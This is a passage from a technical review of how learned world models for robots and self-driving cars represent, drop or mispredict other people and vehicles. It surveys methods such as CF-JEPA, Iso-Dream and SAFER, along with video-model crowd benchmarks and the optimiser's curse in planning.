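Both papers therefore imply that a driving model should keep drivers who react to the car. But if a designer mixes the two definitions, calling other cars uncontrollable in the sense of Liu and colleagues and then dropping whatever is uncontrollable as in *Denoised MDPs*, she removes those same drivers.

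IFactor's policy still leaves out whatever has no effect on the reward. If a robot were rewarded only for progress, the policy would leave out a pedestrian who jumps out of its way, just as *Denoised MDPs* would.

### What follows from treating people as exogenous

The strict definition has a formal version, the exogenous block MDP, which Byrd, Wright and Ha (2026), in *CF-JEPA*, adopt for robot control. It divides the state s into a controllable part sᶜ and an uncontrollable part sᵘ, and assumes that

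T(s′ | s, a) = T_c(sᶜ′ | sᶜ, a) · T_u(sᵘ′ | sᵘ).

T gives the probability of the next state s′. The camera image can mix the two parts, but neither part affects the other's future. The action appears only in the first factor.

A short derivation shows how strong this assumption is. Under a sequence of actions a₀ to a_H₋₁, the probability of a whole future is the product of these factors over all H steps. To get the probability of what happens in sᵘ alone, sum over every possible future of sᶜ, starting from the last step. Each T_c sums to one and disappears, which leaves

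P(sᵘ₁, …, sᵘ_H | s₀, a₀, …, a_H₋₁) = ∏ₜ T_u(sᵘₜ₊₁ | sᵘₜ).

There is no action on the right-hand side. So for any quantity f that depends only on what happens in sᵘ,

E[f | a₀, …, a_H₋₁] = E[f].

The ego's actions cannot change what happens in sᵘ or how likely it is to happen. This is true even if the ego chooses its actions by observing sᵘ, because none of the inputs to T_u depends on those actions.

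Suppose sᵘ includes the woman in the hospital corridor and everything about her, including whether she is injured. If the robot drives into her in a rollout, the model predicts that she will keep walking, unaffected by the collision. If the designers add an enormous penalty for injuring her, the model adds the same expected penalty to every plan, so the robot's choice stays the same.

A planner can still avoid her if its cost compares the two parts, for example by penalising any plan that brings the robot too close to her. She is then present but non-reactive. The planner loses this protection if it uses only sᶜ.

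### Planning on the controllable part alone

CF-JEPA does read only sᶜ. It starts from LeWorldModel, the JEPA that lost the ball in Pong, and splits the 192 numbers of its latent state into a controllable part zᶜ of 128 and an uncontrollable part zᵘ of 64. The training loss has four terms,

L = L_fwd + α L_inv + β L_adv + γ L_SIGReg.

- **L_fwd** is the prediction error. Each part has its own predictor, and only the one for zᶜ receives the action.
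- **L_inv**, the inverse loss, is the error of the kind of action-guessing network that kept the bats in Pong, here applied only to zᶜ.
- **L_adv** comes from a second network that tries to guess the action from zᵘ. Training reverses its gradient when it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make this network fail.
- **L_SIGReg** is the penalty against collapse.

The planner uses the cross-entropy method to minimise

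C = Σₖ ‖zᶜₖ − zᶜ_goal‖,

the distance between the controllable part and that of a goal image, added up over the steps of the rollout. Nothing in zᵘ enters the sum.

To test this, Byrd and colleagues added coloured rectangles that slide along the edges of the image at constant speed. With two rectangles, LeWorldModel succeeded in 7% of trials at reaching a target with a thin simulated arm. A rival model that applies the inverse loss to its whole latent state succeeded in 10%, and CF-JEPA in 48%. On a task of pushing a T-shaped block, the three scored 1%, 86% and 87%, so the inverse loss alone was enough for that task. The split helped more as the number of rectangles grew. With 64 rectangles, the rival's score on the block task fell to 27%, and CF-JEPA's to 57%.

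These gains show why designers want filters, since two rectangles unrelated to the task were enough to ruin an unfiltered model.

The split lowers performance in clean scenes. Without rectangles, CF-JEPA scored 78% on the block task, against 96% for LeWorldModel. Byrd and colleagues suggest that L_SIGReg forces the model to fill zᵘ even when the scene contains nothing uncontrollable, so information the planner needs ends up there. Their probes fit this explanation, since zᶜ held more accurate information about the block's position and angle when training included rectangles. Some information about the block seems to have gone to zᵘ, even though the robot can control the block by pushing it.

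It is unclear whether the encoder would put a person in zᶜ or zᵘ. A passer-by's movements are little help in predicting the robot's action, so L_inv creates little pressure to encode her in zᶜ. If she steps back whenever the robot speeds up, her movement does help predict the action, and L_adv would then push her reaction out of zᵘ. As a result, zᵘ might contain a pedestrian who never reacts to the robot. Nobody has tested this, as the experiments contained only rectangles.

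The rectangles also satisfy the assumption by construction, because they never touch the robot or cover the part of the image where the task takes place. Byrd and colleagues expect the method to fail when something uncontrollable interferes with the task directly, for instance by hiding it from view. They write that "a person working next to the robot" would require extending the model.

### Other agents on the list of distractors

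*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) goes further in what it labels as noise. Its system stacks several JEPAs, each predicting further ahead than the one below. An appendix divides what the camera sees into a background that stays fixed during an episode, a foreground that the agent controls, and distractors (for example, "other agents, shadows") that move unpredictably and independently of the agent's actions.

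In their navigation test, the distractor was a dot that wandered through four rooms independently of the ego and occasionally jumped to a random place. The dot's position was harder to recover with probes at each higher level of the stack, while the ego's position stayed easy to recover at every level. This is the right outcome for that dot, because it never collided with the ego and had no bearing on the task.

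A shadow also fits their definition, but many agents don't. A driver who brakes when the ego changes lanes is not independent of the ego's actions, and a forklift that can block a doorway is relevant to the task. The theory covers agents that ignore the ego, not other agents in general.

When planning with H-JEPA, Zhang, Terver and colleagues score the first level's rollouts by converting them into the second level's latent space and measuring their distance to a subgoal there. If the second level has dropped a person, she adds nothing to the score, even if the first level, which keeps more detail, still represents her.

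### Measuring how much other traffic matters to the model

A planner that compares latent states has a real problem with traffic. If a lorry drives past while the robot stands still, the latent state moves, and the robot may seem to have moved closer to its goal or further from it. Shi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Visual Dynamics for World Model Planning*, measured how large this effect is. They recorded the same scene four times, with the ego moving or still and the other objects moving or still. Writing z₁₀ for the latent state when only the ego moves, z₀₁ when only the others move and z₀₀ when nothing does, they computed

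E_A = E‖z₁₀ − z₀₀‖²,  E_B = E‖z₀₁ − z₀₀‖²,

and took the ratio E_B/E_A. It was 0.49 in MetaDrive and 0.09 in CARLA, two driving simulators, for the models they label LeWorldModel. In MetaDrive, then, the other traffic moved the latent state about half as much as the ego did, measured in squared distance. Both simulators showed the scene from above, so the ratios may not carry over to a camera on a car.

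The ratios are also evidence against the simple claim that latent models leave other vehicles out, since an encoder that dropped all traffic would have given a ratio of zero.

Shi and colleagues then trained a projection that keeps mainly the ego's motion, which cut the MetaDrive ratio to 0.003. But their full system, FactorWorld, has separate factors for the scene, the ego and everything else that moves, and it uses all three to correct the planner's estimates of where the goal and the obstacles are.

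One of their experiments shows that a planner can become more consistent without becoming more successful. In a small grid world with a moving ball, they changed only the ball's movement and checked whether the planner still chose the same first action. It did so 40% of the time with the full latent state and 90% of the time with the ego projection. In a separate test, the planner reached its goal in 6 of 50 episodes with the projection and 10 of 50 with the full state. That difference is too small to show that filtering did harm.

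The experiments provide less evidence on whether the separate factor for other traffic protects anyone. When Shi and colleagues replaced that factor with one from a different grid-world episode, the success rate stayed at 82.4%. The planner could still detect the ball through the full latent state, so it may not have needed the extra factor. In the driving tests, the traffic followed preset courses, and an episode counted as a success if the car got within five metres of its goal, even if it had hit something.

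*CausalDreamer* (Jha, Lukas and colleagues, 2026) also sorts information without discarding it. It divides the latent state of a pretrained video model into four groups, one for each cell of the grid, and trains a reward predictor on the two relevant groups. The four groups together must still reconstruct the original latent state, and the model predicts future values for all of them. The encoder uses the action directly only to form the two controllable groups, but the model that predicts future values also receives the action and can learn that it affects the other two. On ten familiar tasks, planning scores rose from 0.175 to 0.199, on a scale where random actions score 0 and an expert scores 1. These results show that sorting can help a planner, but the tasks were robot control, mazes and simple games, so they don't show how the method treats pedestrians.

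### Rolling other vehicles forward

The best evidence that a planner benefits from keeping other road users comes from a system that can also discard them. Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2022), in *Iso-Dream*, train one branch of a world model on what the ego controls and another on what it doesn't,

sₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | sₜ, aₜ),  zₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | zₜ).

This is the exogenous assumption again, with z for the uncontrollable part. The designers then decide, from what they know about the task, which of two policies to train:

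aₜ ~ π( · | sₜ)  or  aₜ ~ π( · | sₜ, zₜ, …, zₜ₊τ).

The first policy ignores the uncontrollable branch. Pan, Zhu and colleagues used it for simulated bodies moving in front of unrelated videos, such as one of sea waves. A walking figure scored 911 with this policy, compared with 655 for DreamerV2, an earlier member of the Dreamer family. For driving they used the second policy, which chooses each action using predictions of where the other vehicles will be over the next few steps. In CARLA, the system drove significantly better with these predictions than without them.

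A later version relaxes the assumption that other drivers never react. In Iso-Dream++, which Pan, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Isolated Imaginations*, describe, a small network decides at each moment whether the ego is affecting the other vehicles. If it is, a gate opens and the next uncontrollable state depends on the ego as well:

zₜ₊₁ ~ p( · | zₜ, wₜsₜ), with wₜ either 0 or 1.

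The test was a simulated highway with 30 other moving vehicles. After 500,000 training steps, Iso-Dream++ reached an average return of about 60, Denoised MDP about 25 and DreamerV2 about 10. These systems differ in several ways, so the comparison with Denoised MDP doesn't isolate the effect of keeping other vehicles in the model. A better comparison is between versions of Iso-Dream++. The version with no look-ahead did significantly worse than those with 5, 10 or 15 steps of look-ahead.

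Without the gate, the model did not predict that other drivers would slow down when the ego car changed lanes, so in heavy traffic the policy tended to stay behind the vehicle in front. With the gate, it overtook. A model with non-reactive agents can therefore make a driving policy too cautious, like the robot that stops in the hospital corridor.

Overtaking more is an improvement only if the other vehicles do slow down. The return doesn't show whether they do, because it combines progress along the road with penalties for collisions and steering. The collision penalty is also small, since an impulse of 10,000 in the simulator's units cancels out only one metre of progress. The gate acts only on the first step of each look-ahead, after which the model predicts the other vehicles without using the ego's later actions. Iso-Dream++ can therefore predict that a driver will begin to brake for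 the ego, but not how that driver will respond to what the ego does next.

### Keeping only what predicts reward

Some models have no separate part for other agents and no explicit rule for removing them. A value-equivalent model only has to match the real environment's rewards and values for the plans it will compare, not predict what the scene will look like. MuZero, the best-known example, can drop anything from its latent state, including other agents, that doesn't help predict rewards, values or good moves.

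Suppose a hospital robot loses one point per second until it reaches its room, and a woman in the corridor will jump out of its way without slowing it down. Every sequence of actions then earns the same reward as it would in an empty corridor. A value-equivalent model may give the two corridors the same latent state, in which case no plan could take her into account. If the reward also includes a penalty for contact, the corridors differ, because she might not jump in time, so driving at full speed has a lower expected reward than in the empty corridor.

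How well these models represent other agents depends entirely on the reward. In chess, MuZero has to account for what the opponent can do, however unpredictable the opponent is, because the opponent's moves affect who wins. A model can leave out a bystander who doesn't affect the reward, even if her movements are easy to predict.

An older technique, bisimulation, merges states that have the same expected reward and lead to equivalent next states. Wang, Du and colleagues describe it as removing information that is irrelevant to the reward while keeping relevant information, even if the agent can't control it. For example, it would keep weather that affects the reward but drop a bird that doesn't.

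Latent-action models filter in a different place. They learn from videos that have no record of anyone's actions, which includes most of the internet. One network looks at two consecutive frames and produces a short code c for what changed, and another predicts the second frame from the first frame and the code:

cₜ = q(xₜ, xₜ₊₁),  x̂ₜ₊₁ = p(xₜ, cₜ).

Designers want the code c to represent the robot's action, so that a planner can later choose it. But the change between two frames also includes the movements of everyone else in view, and a code that describes a passer-by's step is useless as a command to a robot. Designers therefore treat these movements as noise and try to keep them out of c by making it very small or by adding some videos with known actions.

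Removing the pedestrian's movement from the code c doesn't have to remove her from the model, because she is still in the frame xₜ and the second network can predict her next step from there. It can even prevent a mistake, since a planner that chooses c freely would otherwise choose her next step along with the robot's. The risk is that the second network has to predict her movement from the first frame alone, and with a squared-error loss it will again predict the average pedestrian.

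### When filtering is harmless

Whether a designer can safely filter out a person depends on two questions. The first is whether the person's presence changes every plan's reward by the same amount. If it does, the best plan is the same with or without the person in the model. If it doesn't, because the person could block the robot or because the reward penalises hitting people, filtering makes the planner worse even as measured by its own reward. Ordinary testing can reveal this failure if the tests include people and count collisions.

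A person passes the second test if no available plan changes what happens to her. Someone behind a glass wall and the people in a video playing in the background pass both tests, so removing them from the model does no harm. The pedestrian who jumps clear of a robot rewarded only for progress passes the first test but fails the second. Leaving her out of the model never lowers the robot's score, so testing against that score cannot reveal the problem.

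Whether a person can be treated as exogenous also changes from moment to moment. A woman at the far end of a thirty-metre corridor is exogenous for practical purposes over the next second, because nothing the robot does will alter her step in that time. Once she is two metres away, almost anything the robot does will affect how she moves. CF-JEPA's structure applies the same separation at both distances, whereas the gate in Iso-Dream++ can open as she gets closer. The gate would have to learn when to open from recordings in which people and robots came near each other.

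## Do video world models keep other people in the scene?

Video models can't leave people out as easily as the latent models above, because training compares their output with recorded footage or a fixed encoding of it. People can still disappear from their output in three ways.

In a *rendering* failure, the model draws a visible person wrongly, for example by merging her with someone else or having her dissolve while walking. In a *memory* failure, the camera turns away from a person and she is gone when it turns back. In a *behaviour* failure, the model keeps drawing the person correctly, but she does something people don't do.

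These faults would affect the hospital robot for different lengths of time. Replanning from a fresh image limits a rendering failure to one set of rollouts, but the new image won't show a woman who has gone behind a corner. If the model no longer represents her, every rollout will show free space there until she reappears.

### Crowds in five open video models

*PEDRA* (Appelle and Lynch, 2025) tested how well five video models draw groups of pedestrians: Wan2.1, HunyuanVideo, Open-Sora 2.0, LTX-Video and CogVideoX1.5. It tested each in a version that starts from text and one that starts from an image. None takes actions as input, so none is a world model in the sense used here, but developers build world models on top of them. For example, *OverSeer* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2026) presents a two-player model built on a later version of Wan.

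For the text test, a language model wrote 20 scene descriptions for each of nine combinations of crowd density and type of movement. Each video model produced five clips per description, or 900 clips of about five seconds each.

Appelle and Lynch then worked out everyone's path from the pixels. A tracking program drew a box around each person in each frame, and they used the middle of the box's bottom edge as the position of the feet. Other networks estimated the camera's position and the distance to each point in the picture, which let them convert the position of the feet to metres on the ground. If the average person came out shorter than 1.4 metres or taller than 2, they rescaled the scene. They compared the results with ten public datasets of real pedestrians.

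| | Real data | Wan | HunyuanVideo | Open-Sora | LTX-Video | CogVideoX |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in view (mean) | 13.8 | 56.8 | 35.4 | 22.8 | 33.8 | 28.5 |
| Detections in collision | 1.2% | 5.3% | 9.9% | 2.7% | 7.6% | 5.8% |
| Walking speed (m/s) | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Tracks ending mid-frame | no figure | 29.2% | 29.1% | 31.9% | 32.2% | 33.6% |

All five models put more people in the scene than the real data contain, partly because a third of the prompts asked for crowds. The number of people varied with the prompt, averaging 4.8 for sparse scenes and 74.8 for crowded ones.

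A collision here means that two people come within 10 centimetres of each other. Crowding explains some of the excess, because the rate rose from 1.7% in sparse scenes to 7.6% in crowded ones. It can't explain all of it, because the sparse scenes had about a third as many people as the real ones and still had more collisions. Some of the recorded collisions may be measurement errors, though, since 10 centimetres is a small margin for positions estimated from a synthetic video.

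A tracker loses people when someone walks in front of them as well as when they vanish, so the last row doesn't mean that three people in ten vanish. It also has no real-world figure for comparison. The image test is fairer because it compares the models' videos with real ones. Appelle and Lynch took 530 frames from ETH and UCY, two datasets of real crowds filmed from above, had the models continue them, and ran the same tracker over the real videos. The difference in how often tracks ended mid-frame was smallest for LTX-Video (0.13) and largest for Open-Sora (0.51), on a normalised scale where 0 means no difference. The measure ignores direction, so it doesn't show whether the generated tracks ended more or less often than the real ones. People do vanish in the clips, and HunyuanVideo's clips often ended with fewer people than they started with.

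Appelle and Lynch found that the leading models have "an effective prior for plausible multi-agent behavior". In the generated videos, pedestrians mostly kept to pavements. When a train pulled in, its doors opened and people got on, and shoppers leaving a market formed a funnel at the exit. A conventional crowd simulator needs an expert and a lot of tuning to produce such behavior. So the models have learned a good deal about how people move together, even though people are hard to predict.

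In most of the failures, the models didn't keep individuals separate and intact. Pedestrians merged, and in some crowded scenes they became a fluid mass that the tracker couldn't follow. Some walked through each other "as if the other approaching agents are completely absent", which is a failure of behaviour as well as rendering.

These faults were worst for background figures that covered few pixels, as expected from a loss that gives small people little weight. Data filtering may also have contributed. Wan's developers removed "crowded street scenes" from the training data to get clearer motion, and HunyuanVideo's developers filtered out clips with more than five people when fine-tuning for some uses. If this filtering caused the faults in crowds, they have nothing to do with how predictable people are. Heavy compression could also blur individuals together, but it doesn't explain how the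 models ranked. LTX-Video and Open-Sora compress the picture most, yet LTX-Video's pedestrians were the easiest to track in the image test and Open-Sora had the fewest collisions in the text test.

### Why most models take one agent's actions

An interactive world model also needs an action, and most accept actions from only one agent. Write h for the history, a for the ego's action, b for the actions of everyone else and o′ for the next frame. The model then has to learn

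p(o′ | h, a) = Σ_b p(b | h, a) · p(o′ | h, a, b).

The first factor describes how the others will behave, and the second describes what the scene will look like once everyone has acted. A model that receives a but not b has to learn both factors together from the footage, without labels to distinguish changes that somebody chose from other changes.

One reason for this design is that a typical recording has one camera and one log of controls. Savva, Michel and colleagues (2026), in *Solaris*, built their own recording system to train a two-player model of Minecraft because they found no public one that could record coordinated play with both pictures and controls. Even when several people play, developers often use only one player's controls. Hu, Volhejn and colleagues (2026), in *MIRA*, give the example of the World and Human Action Model, which learned from four-against-four matches but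 takes a single player's inputs and treats the other seven players as part of the environment.

Training on several players also takes more compute. In MIRA, a training step with four players processes about four times as many views as a step with one. When Hu and colleagues trained both ways on the same budget, a four-player model trained from scratch collapsed. It recovered when they trained it on single views first or doubled the number of clips.

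The single-agent design is also the natural one for a planner. A robot can choose only its own actions and doesn't know in advance what pedestrians will do, so it needs to know the first factor, p(b | h, a).

Google DeepMind's Genie models turn a text prompt into a world that a user can move through in real time. Parker-Holder and Fruchter (2025) announced the third version in *Genie 3* and listed the interaction of several independent agents in a shared environment as a limitation, calling it "an ongoing research challenge". Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, reported the launch of Genie 4 on 28 October 2026. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* advertises characters that move and behave naturally, but it repeats the limitation in almost the same words and extends it to interactions with users.

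It also warns that object permanence can drift, especially in longer sessions or when the user moves around. This is a limit on memory, unlike the other limit, which concerns behaviour. Genie 3's memory reached back about a minute, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter illustrated it with trees that looked the same each time they came back into view. People are a harder test because a model can restore a tree by copying its last appearance, but someone who was walking a minute ago should now be somewhere else.

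### Giving the model everyone's actions

Several models from 2026 take the actions of every agent as input. This removes the first factor from the formula, because the model no longer has to predict what the other agents will do. It only has to show the results consistently in every agent's view. Running a separate single-agent model for each player wouldn't ensure this consistency, because nothing would make their outputs agree.

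Solaris generates video from the opening frames of two Minecraft players and the actions both players then take. Savva and colleagues trained it on 12.64 million frames of play by programmed bots. They tested it on five kinds of episode by having a vision-language model answer a factual question about each generated video, such as whether one player could see the other.

- **Movement**: one player moves and the other watches. Solaris was right 68% of the time.
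- **Grounding**: one player turns away and back while the other keeps watching. The first should lose sight of the second and then see them again (63%).
- **Memory**: both turn away, pause and turn back (38%).
- **Building**: one player builds a simple shape, which should appear in the other's view (21%).
- **Consistency**: both turn to face new terrain, and their views should match only if they turned the same way (71%).

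Solaris failed the memory test more often than not, although the test only requires the partner to be standing where they were a moment ago. It did better at grounding, where one player's view shows the other throughout. Apart from the opening frame, the model uses a rolling window of 24 frames, or 1.2 seconds of play, so it has little information about a partner who has been out of both views for longer than that. Savva and colleagues say that it loses track of the players' shared context when they leave each other's view.

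Wu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *MultiWorld*, worked on a different problem, which is matching actions to agents. Suppose a model encodes each player's action with the same function f and adds up the results. Then

f(left) + f(right) = f(right) + f(left),

so the model can't tell whether the first player went left and the second right, or the reverse. MultiWorld multiplies each agent's code by a different rotation R before combining them. R₁f(left) + R₂f(right) is generally different from R₁f(right) + R₂f(left), so the ambiguity disappears. The model also gives more weight to the actions of agents who are moving than to those of agents standing still. To keep the views consistent, it combines them into a shared description of the scene in three dimensions.

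Wu and colleagues tested a video world model on 100 hours of people playing the two-player game *It Takes Two*, and on simulated tasks with two to four robots. The model beat simpler designs on picture quality, agreement between views and following the actions it received. These metrics don't measure how well a model predicts an agent whose actions it doesn't know.

MIRA comes closer to that. It simulates Rocket League, a kind of football played with cars, for four players at once, after training on 10,000 hours of play by bots. During training, Hu and colleagues sometimes replaced a player's actions with a marker for "absent", so the model had to predict that car's behavior from the scene. At inference, it can drive any car that no user controls. They call this "a limited form of agent modeling". It restores the formula's first factor for chosen players, though the model learns how bots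 drive.

Hu and colleagues also tested how well a single-player version of their model followed its controls. They trained a second network to recognise key presses from video, then divided its accuracy on generated clips by its accuracy on reconstructions of real ones. A score of 1 would mean that key presses were as easy to recognise in the generated clips as in the reconstructions. Image quality levelled off early in training, while the control score kept rising. Adding footage beyond about 50 hours also improved control but not image quality. Scores were lowest for rare controls, such as reversing.

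This fits the earlier argument that training puts more pressure on a video model to show a pedestrian than to predict her next move correctly. The test used actions the model had been given, so predicting actions it hasn't been given is probably even harder.

### Reunions

OverSeer deals directly with people who go out of sight. The view from a player's head is a poor record of where everyone is, because the whole picture changes whenever the player turns. A fixed camera's picture changes only when something in the world moves, so Li and colleagues trained OverSeer to generate six fixed camera views alongside the views of its two players. The model is given real footage from the fixed cameras only during training. Afterwards it generates those views itself, and a player who is out of the other's sight can still appear in one of them.

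To save computation, the model stores the first frame of each fixed view, then only a short code for what has changed. With an ordinary reconstruction loss, this code could still use its capacity on the static background, much as the JEPAs in the Pong experiment kept the scoreboard but lost the ball. Li and colleagues added a loss term that gives more weight to the changing parts of the picture.

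The tests cover three situations in Minecraft. In the first, two players separate and return to where they started. In the second, they travel by separate routes and meet somewhere new. In the third, they watch something begin, such as a chair catching fire, then leave and come back. A vision-language model with access to the game's records judged each episode, and the table gives the percentage that each world model got right.

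| Model | Reunion at the start | Reunion elsewhere | Event out of sight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solaris | 0.0 | 6.2 | 12.5 |
| γ-World | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
| OverSeer without fixed cameras | 25.0 | 16.7 | 20.8 |
| OverSeer | 60.2 | 37.9 | 40.5 |

Li and colleagues summarise this as 0 to 12.5% for earlier models and 38 to 60% for theirs. The 12.5% comes from the test about events, and the earlier models' best result for restoring a partner was 6.2%. The fixed cameras account for much of the improvement but not all, since even without them OverSeer did better than both rivals. It was slightly worse than the best rival at building and clearly worse at movement, where a longer memory helps little.

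The failures would be hard to notice from image quality alone. FID, a common measure of image quality, compares the statistics of generated and real frames, and lower scores are better. In the first test, Solaris scored 17.1 and OverSeer 14.0, which is fairly close, but Solaris got every episode wrong. It often produced a realistic landscape with the partner missing.

Even OverSeer's 60% comes from an easier problem than a robot faces. The model receives every action of both players, including those taken out of sight, so in principle it can work out where the partner has gone. The hospital robot has no such record of the woman behind the corner. It would have to remember that she exists and guess what she has been doing, so its problem again includes the behaviour factor.

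### Simulators for driving

*WorldLens* (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) scores models that generate driving video on 24 measures. None checks whether someone who leaves the view is still there when the camera turns back, but some score the rendering of road users separately from their behaviour. For rendering, a classifier checks whether each generated pedestrian or vehicle looks real, and human raters judge body proportions and walking motion. Another measure checks whether each road user looks the same from frame to frame. Raters also score behaviour, marking a model down for sudden collisions or unrealistic crossings. No model did well on everything, and some produced video with convincing textures that broke the laws of physics.

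Liang and colleagues also let existing driving planners steer through the generated worlds. In almost all of them, the car collided with something or left the road. This is a poor result for simulators meant to test planners, but it isn't specific evidence about other agents. A planner may crash because a generated car swerved into it, or because flickering lane markings made it misread the road.

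According to the encyclopedia article *Genie (world model)*, Waymo adopted Genie 3 in February 2026 to create its own world model for driving. Genie 3's developers listed interaction between agents as unsolved, though Waymo may have improved on this with its own training. Where Waymo's engineers set other road users' behaviour by hand, the model only has to draw what they specify, as Solaris does with its players' actions, and the behaviour is as realistic as the engineers make it.

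Checking the model's predictions of other drivers' behaviour is harder. If the simulated car goes ahead where the real one yielded, there is no footage of how the other driver would have responded. Waymo could instead collect many similar encounters in which its cars did go ahead and compare how often real and simulated drivers braked, since one convincing clip of a simulated driver braking doesn't show whether the rate is realistic.

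## How does a planner turn a modelling error into a dangerous choice?

Whether a wrong prediction about another road user changes the plan depends on the size of the error, the costs the planner weighs, and how it searches.

### One decision

Suppose a car is approaching a parked van, and a person may be about to step out from behind it. Going on at full speed saves 1 unit of cost compared with braking, and hitting the person costs 10,000. The true chance of hitting her is 1%. If braking counts as zero, the expected cost of going is

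0.01 × 10,000 − 1 = 99,

so a planner with the right model brakes. With a model that leaves the person out, the expected cost is

0 × 10,000 − 1 = −1,

and the planner goes. The planner's arithmetic is correct both times. Ordinary driving won't reveal the mistake quickly either, because 99 times out of 100 the car gets past and saves its unit.

The two actions break even at a risk of 0.01%. The planner therefore brakes if the model puts the risk at 0.1% or 30%, even though both estimates are badly wrong. If the model includes the person but puts the risk at 0.005%, the planner doesn't brake, just as it wouldn't if the model left her out.

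Many planners estimate risk from a small number of sampled futures, which adds an error even when the model is perfect. If a collision has a 1% chance of happening, there is an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) that none of 20 samples contains it, and the planner then estimates the risk as zero. In *RAP*, Nishimura, Mercat and colleagues (2022) warn that finite samples often underestimate rare dangers in this way and can make even robust planners overconfident.

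A model's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether a planner using it will make dangerous choices. A model that gets the cost of going ahead wrong by 100 units in one situation out of 10,000, and is exact in the rest, has an average error of only 0.01 units. *A Control Theory of Predictability in Latent World Models* (2026) proves that the planner's loss is controlled by the largest gap between predicted and true cost among the plans it considers.

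Experiments also provide evidence that errors in predicting other vehicles affect the plan. *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) altered two driving models' internal predictions so that a nearby vehicle was predicted to overlap the ego vehicle's path. The models frequently changed their plans, and correcting a wrong prediction often improved the plan. Sometimes, though, the plan was roughly right despite an imperfect prediction.

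### Why searching makes errors worse

Suppose a planner has 128 equally good candidates, and the model's errors are independent and follow a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The model's scores are then correct on average. But the best-looking candidate is on average about 2.6σ worse than it looks, because the planner picks the one with the most favourable error, an effect called the optimiser's curse. With 10 candidates the gap is 1.5σ, and with 1,000 it is 3.2σ.

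When all the candidate plans are equally good, the curse makes the chosen plan look better than it is but doesn't make the choice worse. It can make the choice worse when the model is less accurate about some plans than others. Suppose 64 of the plans keep well clear of people, and the model's errors for these have a standard deviation of 0.1. The other 64 pass close to someone and are actually 1 unit worse, but because people are hard to predict, the errors for these have a standard deviation of 1. The best-looking plan that keeps clear seems about 0.2 units better than it is, while the best-looking close pass seems about 2.3 units better than it is. That is more than enough to hide the 1-unit disadvantage, so the planner almost always picks a close pass. An unbiased model can therefore send a planner towards people because it predicts them badly.

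This calculation assumes that errors are independent. If a model leaves out a person, it makes much the same error about every plan that passes through her, so a longer search adds little to the danger.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, tested how a longer search affects whether plans succeed. They ran the cross-entropy method on released latent world models and executed the current plan in a simulator after every round. When the task was to steer through a door in a wall, 56% of plans succeeded after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted cost kept falling. In one failure, the model predicted that the plan would reach the goal, but it ended on the wrong side of the wall. In seven of the thirteen combinations of model, task and planner they tested, the final plan failed on 14% to 68% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved.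 In the other six, it failed on at most 8% of them.

The predicted cost barely distinguished bad plans from good ones. Checking whether the predicted states matched the planned actions raised success on the wall task from 39% to 76%. None of the tasks involved people, and since the check concerns the ego's own movements, it probably wouldn't detect a missing pedestrian. In its failures on the wall task, the planner also exploited a fault in the released data, where some position labels didn't match the pictures.

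A planner's optimism can come from its value estimate as well as from its search. *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026) compares several planners' predicted returns with the returns they received. Every planner overestimated its return, by 2.05 to 2.19 units at the shortest planning horizon and 2.41 to 2.56 at the longest. But a planner that followed gradients overestimated hardly more than those that sampled, and the paper attributes the bias to a value estimate that was deliberately trained to favour good outcomes.

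### SAFER and its own crashes

Qu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, state the curse formally for a driving planner. Let J(a) be the model's score for a plan, J\*(a) its true expected score, and e(a) = J(a) − J\*(a) the model's error. Write â for the plan the planner chooses and a\* for the plan that is really best. If the model is unbiased for every fixed plan, then

E[e(â)] ≥ E[J\*(a\*) − J\*(â)] ≥ 0.

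On average, the planner overestimates its chosen plan by at least as much as it loses by not choosing the best one. The proof is short. The chosen plan scores at least as high as a\* in the model, and the model is right about a\* on average. They also show that

J\*(a\*) − J\*(â) ≤ e(â) − e(a\*),

so the loss depends on the errors for just two plans. Better data about plans the planner would never pick, and which are not the best, does nothing to tighten this bound.

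The world model learned from 22 million steps of simulated driving, including about 30,000 collisions caused by weaker drivers and staged mistakes. Its input was a map-like view from above that showed pedestrians and vehicles. The planner scored 128 sampled plans in each of two rounds, plus seven at or near the action of a policy that imitated an expert. The table gives results from 76 simulated routes, each driven three times.

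| Controller | Driving score | Routes completed | Pedestrian collisions per 100 km | Red lights run per 100 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation policy, no planning | 0.647 | 85.1% | 19.5 | 1.3 |
| Planner | 0.620 | 91.7% | 20.6 | 5.7 |
| Planner with collision penalty | 0.702 | 94.7% | 12.7 | 4.3 |
| The same, trained further on its own driving | 0.768 | 93.4% | 8.8 | 1.3 |
| The same, with more pedestrian data | 0.801 | 89.0% | 5.5 | 1.6 |

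Planning alone completed more routes and ran over four times as many red lights, while the driving score did not change significantly. We would expect this pattern from a search that finds optimistic errors, but an objective that penalises running red lights too lightly would also produce it. The collision penalty, which comes from a separate network that predicts the chance of a crash, cut pedestrian collisions by more than a third. Training on the planner's own driving helped further, but only when it updated the reward and risk predictions as well as the predicted motion. Updating the predicted motion alone left pedestrian collisions at 14.7.

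The model predicted nearly all the crashes replayed from its training data but missed nearly all of those the final system was involved in. Qu and colleagues gave the model the actions that had led to each recorded crash. From one second before impact, it predicted a collision with a probability above 50% in 95% to 97% of cases. For crashes that the final system caused or suffered, it did so in only 4% of those with vehicles and 5% of those with pedestrians.

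The way a planner selects plans would produce such a gap between recorded crashes and its own. If it rejects every plan for which the model predicts a collision, it will crash mainly when the model fails to predict one. Qu and colleagues don't attribute the gap to this effect, known as the optimiser's curse, and the recorded crashes were also easier to predict because the model had trained on them. Still, a model's success at predicting other drivers' crashes is weak evidence that it will predict the crashes of a planner that relies on it.

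### Seeing and doing

The hospital robot's model learned from accurate recordings that speeding up makes pedestrians move aside, because the operators had sped up only after a pedestrian began to make room. Driving records have the same bias, since people mostly go when they can tell the other driver is about to yield.

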